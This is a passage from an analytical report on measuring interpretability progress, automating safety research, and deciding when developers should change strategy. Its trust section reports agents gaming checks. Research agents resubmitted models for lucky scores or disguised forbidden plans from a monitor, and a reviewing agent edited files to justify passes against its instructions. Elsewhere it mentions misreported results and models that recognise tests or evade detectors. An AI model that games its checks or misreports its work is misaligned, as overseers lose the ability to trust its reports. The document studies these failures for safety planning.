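This can also distort the measure of progress. Suppose auditors expose 50 per cent of flaws with black-box tools alone and 55 per cent when they add white-box tools. A year later, with new models whose reasoning reveals less, the figures are 40 and 50 per cent. The gap has grown from 5 points to 10, which looks like progress in interpretability, yet auditors are missing more flaws than before. A series that kept testing the 2026 models would show no change. An assessor should therefore report the total share of flaws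 exposed in each year's new models alongside the gap.

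## Estimating how much automated research could speed up progress

If the amount that auditors have to read grows eightfold each year, people won't be able to read it all. Many hopeful estimates for interpretability therefore assume that AI systems will take over much of the work, which could include labelling features, running audits, or doing the research that produces new tools. These jobs differ greatly in difficulty, and good results in labelling are only weak evidence that an AI system can do research.

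### Labelling features and circuits

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used one language model to label the neurons of another. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, an explainer model proposes a label for a feature, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A simulator model then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. If the predictions correlate poorly with the real activations, the explainer proposes another label.

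Suppose the real activations on four new texts are 0, 2, 8 and 10, and the simulator predicts 1, 1, 9 and 9. The correlation is 0.97, so the label is good. If the label were only "computer code" and all four texts contained code, the simulator would predict nearly the same value for each, and the correlation would be close to zero.

Circuits are harder to label, because an explainer has to work out what each part contributes to the whole. *MechRL* (2026) divides the discovery of a circuit into three steps: choosing a behaviour, drawing the network as a graph of connected parts, and removing parts until only those needed for the behaviour remain. Its agent automates the removal, a search over tens of thousands of connections, but people still have to explain the parts that are left.

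In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to use an agent to explain what each part of a circuit does. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so each of the 163 parts in the networks' circuits had a right answer. For each part, the agent looked at activations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran an experiment to test it. If the result refuted the proposal, the agent made another.

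Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four different language models. The best score for choosing a part's role from five categories was 79 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. The best score for describing what the whole circuit does was 83 per cent. But the written descriptions of single parts, which an auditor would need most, scored at best 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but went wrong when testing it, because their plan was incomplete or their code didn't run. The circuits were also small, averaging about two parts each. On a ten-part circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, the better of two agents explained eight parts correctly.

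Testing such agents on circuits that people have already explained can give misleading results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the circuits from six published analyses. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit, yet it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed batch of results and a single attempt. Claude could also list the parts of the "Mary and John" circuit from memory. When the researchers mixed noise into the experimental results for that circuit, accuracy dropped substantially only once noise made up more than 70 per cent of each result. This suggests that the model used the evidence to some extent, but how much it relied on memory is unknown.

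The published answers weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases, so an agent that disagreed with the published label might have been right.

### Running audits

Auditing agents can already find some of the flaws that researchers plant in models, but their success rates come from auditing games that differ too much to show a trend. Behavioural audits are now largely automatic. In Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, one model invents a scenario that might lead the target model to misbehave and talks to the target over several turns, and another model grades the transcript.

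It is practical to repeat an audit like this after every change to a model. In the main experiments of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train small models to do better on public safety benchmarks, then used Petri as a final test that had played no part in choosing the methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every kind of failure. In later experiments on larger models, the agents tried to improve the Petri score itself and succeeded, but the score was then no longer an independent check on their work. Chen and colleagues guarded against one way of gaming it by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being tested.

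Petri uses only inputs and outputs, so its success is not progress in interpretability. If anything, behavioural audits that take little effort raise the standard white-box tools have to beat.

### Doing the research

The experiments by Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, are the most impressive demonstration of automated safety research so far. They concern alignment training, which changes how a model behaves, rather than interpretability. The team chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, write up a method, and train a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

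The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of tests before training and 80 per cent after it, the method scored one half, because it gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest.

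For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, thirty agent runs that started from a researcher's idea did only about as well as thirty that didn't.

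The team picked these failures partly because public benchmarks already measured them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without such benchmarks. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning conference papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data in a table has changed. They gave each question to an agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work.

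The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to settle much. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

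Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. However, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

The closest evidence on interpretability comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which assessed 30 projects in the field. An agent carried out 20 of them, half replications and half open questions, and people carried out the other ten. More than 90 per cent failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed a check of whether the plan, code and conclusions agreed. In one replication, the agent reported strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. The human projects also had broken code and missing experiments, so these problems are not unique to AI.

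| Study | Work that AI did | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Explaining parts of known circuits | Interpretability | Up to 79 per cent of roles right, descriptions at most 0.59 out of 1 |
| Haklay and colleagues | Explaining published circuits | Interpretability | No consistent gain from designing its own experiments |
| Bai and colleagues | Whole projects | Interpretability | Over 90 per cent failed a reproducibility check (a third of the projects were by people) |
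| Chen and colleagues | Developing training methods | Alignment training | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures compared |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answering open questions | Machine learning in general | Both papers rejected |

The best result comes from a task outside interpretability with a clear score and quick experiments. Some interpretability work, such as reducing the compute needed to train a dictionary, resembles that task. Finding out what a sparse autoencoder's remaining error contains is more like the questions that the agents failed to answer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Automation is therefore likely to help most with obstacles that mainly require engineering work.

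### From faster work to fewer years

Even very fast agents speed up a field only to the extent that its work passes to them. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point about parallel processors in 1967, and the formula named after him applies here:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that is automated, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share now goes. If agents do 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, the old total of 1 shrinks to 0.2 for the people and 0.08 for the agents. The whole job takes 0.28 of the time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. If checking by people remains a fifth of the original work, the total can never fall below 0.2, so no automation can make the job more than five times faster.

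Suppose an assessor thinks that, at today's pace, useful verification is ten years away.

| Share automated | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed-up | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.5 years |
| 80 per cent | 2 times | 1.7 times | 6 years |
| 80 per cent | 10 times | 3.6 times | 2.8 years |
| 80 per cent | Unlimited | 5 times | 2 years |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.9 years |

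These figures assume that the automation is available today. If it arrives in three years, seven years of work will remain, which will take about two years at 3.6 times the pace. The total is then about five years instead of 2.8.

Nobody seems to have measured p or s for interpretability, and both are easy to overestimate. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each needed only half an hour of training. The team warns that some failures may appear only when a model works for days. Experiments on those failures would run slowly even if an agent could plan them quickly. Timing whole projects with and without agents, from the first question to a result that others have confirmed, would be more reliable than guessing p and s.

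Amdahl's formula also assumes that the work stays the same, so it could understate the gain if cheap agents let researchers attempt work that nobody would have paid people to do. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each researcher. But their agents mostly tried similar methods. For flattery, 98 per cent of the methods had the model learn from its own corrected answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used the same family of training methods. When the team accepted only methods that a judging model rated as novel, the results on Petri were much better for power seeking and worse for flattery. Thousands of similar attempts are useful for tuning a known method, but they may be a slow way to find the new idea that some obstacles require.

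### When people have to check the results

In the November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by changing the model and seeing what happens. He thought the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing the agents and deciding whether to trust them.

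Tan and his colleagues responded by automating the reviewing as well. Their system, MechEvalAgent, receives a project's plan, code, data and report. It checks whether these agree with one another, reruns the code, has another agent reproduce the results, and tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. Bai and colleagues, a group that includes Tan, compared it with human experts on the 30 projects. It agreed with them on more than 80 per cent of judgements and found 67 of the 87 problems they had found, plus 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent when it could not read or run the code. Each project had only one human judge, drawn from three of the researchers, so the human judgements were themselves uncertain.

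People took 2.2 hours on average to check a project. The system usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one, so it was roughly three to four times as fast. Suppose checking takes a fifth of all research time and becomes four times faster, while the rest becomes ten times faster. Research would then take 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 of the original time, and ten years of work would take 1.3 years. If people still did half of the checking themselves, the fraction would be about 0.2, and the same work would take two years. The estimate therefore depends more on how much checking people can safely give up than on whether the agents work ten or twenty times faster.

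Agents could also add to the checking by producing a larger share of wrong results. Suppose half of all results hold up today, but only a quarter of the agents' results do. Researchers then need twice as many attempts for each true finding, and they have to check them all. If 80 per cent of the work is ten times faster, each true finding takes 2 × (0.08 + 0.2), or 0.56, of the time it takes today, so the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 1.8. An automated checker can rerun each project's code and reject those that don't run before anybody reads them, but it won't catch wrong results that are reproducible.

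### Trusting an automated interpreter

A single model that labels every feature may repeat the same mistake throughout, whereas different people would make different mistakes. Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random sample of the labels, perhaps 5 per cent. For a dictionary of 30 million features, that is 1.5 million labels, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person at a minute each. A sample of 1,000 is manageable and would give the overall error rate to within about three percentage points. But if the model mislabels a kind of feature that makes up only one in 10,000, the sample will probably contain no examples of it.

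Adding more automated checkers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the checkers are copies of one model and miss the same errors, one in ten still gets past them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that undetected errors could ruin an automated research programme even if no agent sabotages it and the problem is solvable. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to judge, so agents and people could overlook the same systematic error and become confident that a model is aligned when it isn't. This would be worse than an obvious failure, because nobody would know to keep working on the problem.

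Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But the 2.4 per cent includes only cheating that a monitor detected, and the team notes that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and its developers had to restrict its access.

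An interpreter's claims can be tested without trusting the interpreter. If an agent reports that two attention heads do the same job, somebody can swap their weights and see whether the model's output changes. Haklay and colleagues used this idea to grade how agents and experts had grouped heads. Higher scores mean that heads in the same group are more interchangeable. For the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the experts' groups scored 0.21. The test doesn't need a human explanation for comparison, and it is hard to pass by remembering a paper's vocabulary. However, it shows only whether two heads are alike, not what they do.

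This is a strong reply for positive claims, but a report that a model contains no dangerous mechanism still doesn't identify a specific experiment to run.

Developers could also give the work to a weaker model that they already trust. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks 2 points higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests that a model can do useful safety work on a slightly stronger one. However, the gap in capability was small, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that measured its success.

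Weaker models seem best suited to jobs such as rerunning code and comparing numbers, where the answer is easy to verify. A weaker model can still be dishonest, and its weakness could keep it from recognising what a stronger model is doing. Before relying on a weaker model to interpret stronger ones, developers would need to test whether it can find flaws planted in them.

### Turning a promise into a forecast

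A promise that automated researchers will rescue interpretability only postpones the verdict if its supporters can always reply that the models aren't good enough yet. It becomes a forecast when a supporter names a task close to verification, a date and a success rate, and says beforehand what will count as failure. For example, with invented figures:

> By 31 December 2027, AI agents that receive no research ideas from people will produce a white-box tool that lets a fixed auditing agent expose at least 50 per cent of the flaws in a secret test set, up from the 40 per cent it exposes with the best tools of 2026. The agent will raise false alarms on at most 5 per cent of harmless models, and people will spend no more than 200 hours checking the tool.

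This forecast would be wrong if the agents' tool scored only 43 per cent, if a person had supplied the main idea, or if checking took 2,000 hours. It requires a new tool because a better auditing agent could raise the score with the old tools. It limits the hours of checking because a tool that takes years to check would save little time. The test would need about 385 independent audits with each set of tools to have a good chance of detecting the 10-point difference.

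An assessor can get some evidence before the end of 2027. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the agent's main weakness was testing its own explanations, and nobody could hand the research over to an agent until it does this well. A supporter could forecast that by June 2027 an agent's descriptions of single parts will score 0.8 on a new set of circuits, up from 0.59. If the score hardly rises, the larger forecast becomes much less likely.

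Until such a forecast succeeds, an assessor should keep two estimates, one at today's pace and one with the promised speed-up, and say which of them a conclusion depends on. If the forecast fails, the assessor should drop the faster estimate and keep a record of the failure. Supporters can offer another forecast with a later date, but they should explain why the first one failed. If the forecast succeeds, the assessor can keep the faster estimate, but would need to see confirmed results arriving sooner before concluding that the whole field now moves 3.6 times as fast.

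## Setting the rate of progress below which to change strategy

Deciding whether to continue or stop requires more than an estimate of the field's pace, with or without automation. An assessor also has to work out how fast the field needs to move and how long a developer can wait before it is too late to try something else.

### The decision date and the required rate

Suppose developers need verification in T years, and the best alternative has a lead time of L years between being chosen and working. The decision date is then T − L years from now. If a developer changes strategy later than that, the alternative won't be ready by the deadline.

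The required rate is the remaining gap divided by T. In an invented example, investigators expose 40 per cent of the flaws in a blind test today and need to expose 95 per cent, T is 4 and L is 2. The gap is 55 points, so the required rate is 55/4, or 13.75 points a year. At the decision date, two years away, a programme on schedule would expose 67.5 per cent of flaws, and one that gains only 5 points a year would expose 50 per cent.

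About 60 independent audits are enough to distinguish a programme on schedule from the slower one, with the same error risks as in the earlier sample-size calculation. Fewer audits are needed here because the difference is larger and the assessor compares one measured result with a fixed target. A workable rule is to count the programme as behind if investigators succeed in 33 or fewer of the 60 audits. A programme on schedule would score that low about 3 per cent of the time, and the slower one about 82 per cent of the time.

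The same test often misses a programme that is only slightly too slow. A programme gaining 11 points a year would be at 62 per cent on the decision date and would pass about five times in six, but it would reach only 84 per cent by the deadline.

The assessor should recalculate the required rate after every round, because any shortfall raises the rate needed in the time left. With two years left, the programme at 50 per cent still needs 45 points, or 22.5 a year, which is more than four times its rate so far. Its supporters would need a specific reason to expect such an increase, such as a forecast about automated research that has already partly come true. The final round of audits should finish some months before the decision date, so that others have time to challenge the result.

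### Fast and slow forecasts

T depends on forecasts of AI progress, which vary widely. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In July forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it arrives this century. The institute suspects that its experts are underestimating progress.

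The table applies each date to the invented example, counting from the end of 2026 and keeping L at two years.

| Developers need verification by | T | Required rate | Decision date |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2 years | 27.5 points a year | End of 2026 |
| End of 2030 (the original example) | 4 years | 13.75 points a year | End of 2028 |
| Late 2032 | 6 years | 9.2 points a year | Late 2030 |
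| Start of 2050 | 23 years | 2.4 points a year | Start of 2048 |

These events only approximate when developers will need verification. They may need it earlier, for the systems that come just before. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such systems work. On that view, T could already be close to zero. An assessor will know within about a year whether Anthropic has met his target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

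Averaging the dates to deal with the uncertainty can give a badly misleading required rate. Suppose an assessor gives a 40 per cent chance to a T of 2 years, 40 per cent to 6 years and 20 per cent to 23 years. The average is 7.8 years, which implies a required rate of about 7 points a year. A programme that gains 7 points a year needs nearly eight years, so it succeeds only if the 23-year forecast is right, which has a 20 per cent chance. At 10 points a year it would need five and a half years, and its chance of success would be 60 per cent.

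The Google DeepMind team also gives extra weight to early arrival dates for AGI. The team is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but thinks it is likely enough in the next two to five years to favour work that pays off in that period, because it considers early arrival the most important scenario to influence. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want results within about ten years, because it thinks research progresses faster with regular feedback.

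### Why the line may bend and the target may move

The example uses a straight line mostly for convenience. Each halving of the share of missed flaws may be about equally hard, in which case early gains in percentage points should be larger than later ones. Going from 60 per cent missed to 5 per cent means dividing the missed share by 12, so a programme on schedule would divide it by about 3.5 in the first two years and by 3.5 again in the next two. It would miss about 17 per cent of flaws on the decision date, so the checkpoint would be 83 per cent caught instead of 67.5. A programme that caught 67.5 per cent on that date would be on schedule by the straight line, but if it continued at the same proportional rate it would reach only about 82 per cent by the deadline.

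Progress can also come in jumps, as it did in protein folding. Leo Gao reports in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, so researchers use weaker measures and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. Scores on the strictest measures would stay at zero until a technique first succeeded, so their trend could not help predict when that would happen.

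If progress depends on a breakthrough, a period without progress matters mainly because it leaves less time for one to arrive. Suppose a decisive new method has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that it arrives within four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. After two years without it, the chance that it arrives in the remaining two is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. If the assessor was unsure of the 20 per cent figure, two years without the method are also a reason to lower that estimate.

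The target of 95 per cent is just as doubtful. It may be too low, since planted flaws could be easier to find than accidental ones, and the earlier example required a detection rate of over 99 per cent to certify a model. It may be too high if interpretability is only one safeguard among several. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that no single method will guarantee that a model is aligned, so developers should layer several imperfect ones. He thinks even a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive models would be extremely helpful.

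Using interpretability tools alongside black-box tests changes the required rate of progress. Suppose black-box tests miss 20 per cent of flaws and interpretability tools expose 75 per cent of those. Only 5 per cent of flaws then escape both. If the tools expose 40 per cent of the missed flaws today, they need to gain 35 percentage points in four years, or 8.75 a year. But the assessor would have to measure success on the flaws that black-box tests miss, which are probably the hardest to find by any method. A tool that exposes 75 per cent of all flaws might expose a far smaller share of these.

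An assessor can handle both doubts by repeating the calculation with several curves and targets. A programme that gains 5 points a year is too slow even for the lower target and would need a jump to reach it on time. A programme that gains 10 points a year is on schedule for the lower target but behind for the higher one, so people who disagree about whether it is progressing fast enough should argue about which target to use.

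### The cost of each mistake

Changing strategy is a mistake if the programme would have succeeded in time, and staying is a mistake if it fails. Let C1 be the cost of the first mistake, which includes the tools nobody builds and the trained people who leave. Let C2 be the cost of the second, which is mainly that developers reach the deadline with neither verification nor anything to use in its place. If P is the chance that the programme succeeds in time, the expected cost of changing is P × C1 and the expected cost of staying is (1 − P) × C2. Changing is cheaper when

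P < C2 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If C2 is three times C1, the threshold is 75 per cent, so a developer should change strategy whenever the chance of success is below that, even if the programme will probably succeed.

In the invented example, suppose the assessor initially thinks the programme is equally likely to be on schedule or gaining 5 points a year, and that it would succeed only if it is on schedule. If it passes the test of 60 audits, P rises to about 84 per cent and the developer should keep its strategy. If it fails, P drops to about 4 per cent and the developer should change strategy.

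A more sceptical assessor, who starts with P at 30 per cent, would reach only about 70 per cent after a pass. If her threshold is 75 per cent, she would recommend a change whatever the audits showed, so she has no reason to wait two years for them. She should either recommend the change now or arrange a larger test that could raise P above 75 per cent.

The three-to-one ratio assumes that the alternative would work. Suppose that it has only a one-in-three chance of working, that reaching the deadline without verification is a loss of 3 units, and that losing good tools is a loss of 1. A developer who stays with a failing programme then gives up only a one-in-three chance of avoiding the 3-unit loss, so C2 falls to 1. A developer who drops a programme that would have succeeded loses the tools and also has a two-in-three chance of the 3-unit loss, so C1 rises to 3. The threshold drops from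 75 to 25 per cent. A poor record for interpretability is therefore not enough to justify leaving it, because the decision depends just as much on how good the alternative is.

### Why informed people disagree

People who disagree about whether to continue are often disagreeing about different numbers in this rule.

Hendrycks and Hiscott put P very low in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anybody could compress the behaviour of a frontier model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, where the risks often are. They also point to about 15 years of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. They would let some exploration continue but reduce the field's resources and plan on the assumption that the research will not succeed.

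The compression argument is persuasive against trying to explain a whole model, but weaker against looking for one dangerous aim, because an auditor who finds that aim doesn't need a summary of everything else. The argument applies fully to certifying a model, where unusual cases matter most. The accompanying history is less convincing because it includes saliency maps, which the term "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to exclude. It also ends in May 2025, a few months before Anthropic used a steering vector to correct its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

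Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks has used in his own research. It looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and is closely related to probes and steering vectors. An assessor who counts all white-box tools as interpretability would therefore record a switch to it as a change of method within the field.

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more worried about C1. He has watched neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central, and he fears doing harm by steering people away from a topic that turns out to matter. These examples are a biased sample, because few people remember the fields that were rightly dismissed. Potts also concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o,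 an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without help from interpretability.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial. His near-term plan is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend for today, but the two positions imply very different budgets.

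Gao defends the field's most ambitious goal, fully understanding networks. He accepts that this might be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying. One reason he gives is that developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters because future AI may look very different from today's models. He also sees real progress. The "Mary and John" circuit of 2022 had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, while OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because researchers built the newer models to be readable.

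A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds another reason, which is that the alternatives have limits. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad signs, the model may learn to hide them. Deeper understanding could let developers correct the cause, and might be harder to evade. The same commenter calls a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. That standard is reasonable if T is ten years, but if T is four, an agenda could meet it and still produce those results six years too late.

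Another commenter doubts that anybody could answer every question about a large model, since that would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in it. If the ambitious camp settles for answers that are more reliable than today's, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic camp. The commenter seems right about the goal, but Gao and the DeepMind team also disagree about which research to do next.

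Nanda's change of mind depended heavily on how much time he thinks is left. Wiblin summarises it as a move from a low chance of a very big success to a high chance of a medium one. Nanda no longer sees a way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. Someone who shared his opinion of the research but expected AGI in 2050 could reasonably keep working towards that level of understanding.

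Few of these people put P at zero. The sceptic whose argument opens *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* grants that it is hard to be very confident a new field will fail, and that methods far from useful can slowly become powerful enough. A small chance of success is a reason to keep some research going, but a developer with a threshold of 75 per cent could not rely on it.

### What to change to, and how long it takes

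Nobody seems to have published lead times, measured in years, for the alternatives. Barez and colleagues sort types of interpretability research by expected time to impact, but only as short, medium or long. The figures in this table are rough guesses, which an assessor should replace with estimates from the people who would do the work.

| Alternative | What has to happen first | Lead time | Main weakness |
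|---|---|---|---|
| More behavioural testing and monitoring | Developers expand teams and tools they already have | 6 to 12 months | A model may recognise the tests |
| Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training | Developers filter the data and train a new model | 1 to 2 years | The model may look the knowledge up |
| Models designed for inspection | Researchers cut the extra computing cost | 7 to 10 years | They may never match ordinary models |
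| A pause by one company | Its leaders decide | Weeks | Competitors continue |
| A slowdown across countries | Governments agree on terms and on how to check them | 2 to 5 years, if ever | One refusal could end it |

The first two alternatives supply other evidence that a model is safe. Behavioural testing is the quickest to expand, but the case of Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of relying on it alone. Filtering the training data limits the harm that a bad aim could do, but it doesn't verify the model's aims. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered information about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted acquiring the dangerous capability after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that information. If a developer knows that a model lacks the means to do serious harm, it can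 accept a lower detection rate for hidden aims. A model with search tools could regain some of the missing knowledge, so developers would have to restrict those tools too.

Models designed for inspection would be the most direct replacement for today's methods, but they would take the longest to develop. Sparse models now need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones. If researchers could halve that factor every year, which is only an assumption, the gap would take about 7 to 10 years to close. With T at 4, the decision date for this alternative passed at least three years ago. It could still be worth funding in case T turns out to be longer, or to get a partial version. Gao suggests linking a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow set of inputs, so that researchers could read the part of the existing model that matters most. His nearer aim is a readable version of GPT-1,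 OpenAI's 2018 language model, which he hopes would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2.

The lead time for a political agreement is the hardest to estimate. A commenter on the Google DeepMind team's statement argues that big political changes have often seemed impossible beforehand and inevitable afterwards, because support can spread very quickly once a few influential people change their minds. The lead time might then be short, but nobody could count on that, so a developer can't plan around an agreement as confidently as around a testing programme.

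### Slowing development to move the deadline

The first three alternatives are other ways of meeting the deadline. Slower development postpones it, which increases T and lowers the required rate.

In the invented example, the slow programme exposes 50 per cent of flaws after two years. A two-year delay to the models that need verification would leave the programme four years instead of two and lower its required rate from 22.5 to 11.25 points a year. That is still more than twice its actual pace of 5 points a year. At that pace it needs nine more years, so developers would have to delay the models by seven. A programme that gains 10 points a year would be at 60 per cent and need three and a half more years, so a delay of a year and a half would be enough.

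Slowing AI development is most valuable when interpretability research is advancing steadily but will narrowly miss the deadline. If the research has stalled, no delay will be long enough for it to succeed, and the extra time is useful only for pursuing an alternative. This is a strong practical reason to distinguish a stall from slow progress, even when the research would miss the original deadline either way.

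Amodei proposes a way to obtain a delay of about the right length for the faster programme. He believes that export controls on chips to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years in AI. They could then use part of it to make interpretability more reliable before building truly powerful systems. Without a lead, he expects competition between the two countries to make any slowdown essentially impossible. The companies that hold the lead can use it only once, and the proposal works only if the lead is real and they choose to give some of it up.

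Pausing AI development may also slow interpretability research. Researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently in tests, but according to the Google DeepMind team, they saw little of this in practice until models became capable enough in 2025. A pause would also postpone the stronger AI systems that some people hope will do the research. If a two-year pause halves the speed of interpretability research, it allows only one year's worth of progress at the earlier speed.

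*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's 2023 strategy statement, considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If reality is close to the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic wrote, the response could involve directing collective effort to safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. Critics have objected that Anthropic did not specify what evidence would lead it to call for a halt.

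A decision date and a threshold for P would provide such a trigger. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so models that behave well would be weak evidence against a halt. Blind tests would be more informative because they measure whether anybody would notice if the good behaviour were false.

### Moving resources by degrees

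Besides staying with its current approach or changing completely, the developer can move part of its budget to another approach. This is often better than spending it all on one.

Suppose interpretability has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in time with the whole budget and 30 per cent with half, while the alternative has a 50 per cent chance with the whole budget and 38 per cent with half. If the developer puts everything into the alternative, it has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it splits the budget evenly, the chance that both fail is 0.70 × 0.62, or 43 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 57 per cent. Splitting gives the better chance because, for either approach, the second half of the budget adds less than the first.

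This calculation assumes that the two approaches fail for unrelated reasons. A model capable enough to produce misleading results in behavioural tests might also encode its aims in ways that white-box tools can't read, which would reduce the benefit of splitting the budget. Splitting can also leave both teams too small. If the approaches had only a 15 and a 20 per cent chance of success on half the budget each, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 32 per cent, and the developer should choose one approach.

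Spending a little on the alternative early can also let the developer decide later. Suppose the developer spends a tenth of the budget now on hiring and pilot studies for the alternative, and this cuts L from two years to one. In the invented example, the decision date then moves from the end of the second year to the end of the third. By then the programme on schedule would be at about 81 per cent and the slow one at 55. About 20 independent audits would be enough to tell them apart, instead of 60, and the developer would also have a third year of results.

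Barez and colleagues recommend spreading investment across interpretability, behavioural evaluation, training methods, monitoring and governance. They warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. They also warn that refusing to release any model until researchers fully understand it would deprive users of its benefits and researchers of evidence from real use. They advise funders considering a large investment to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money.

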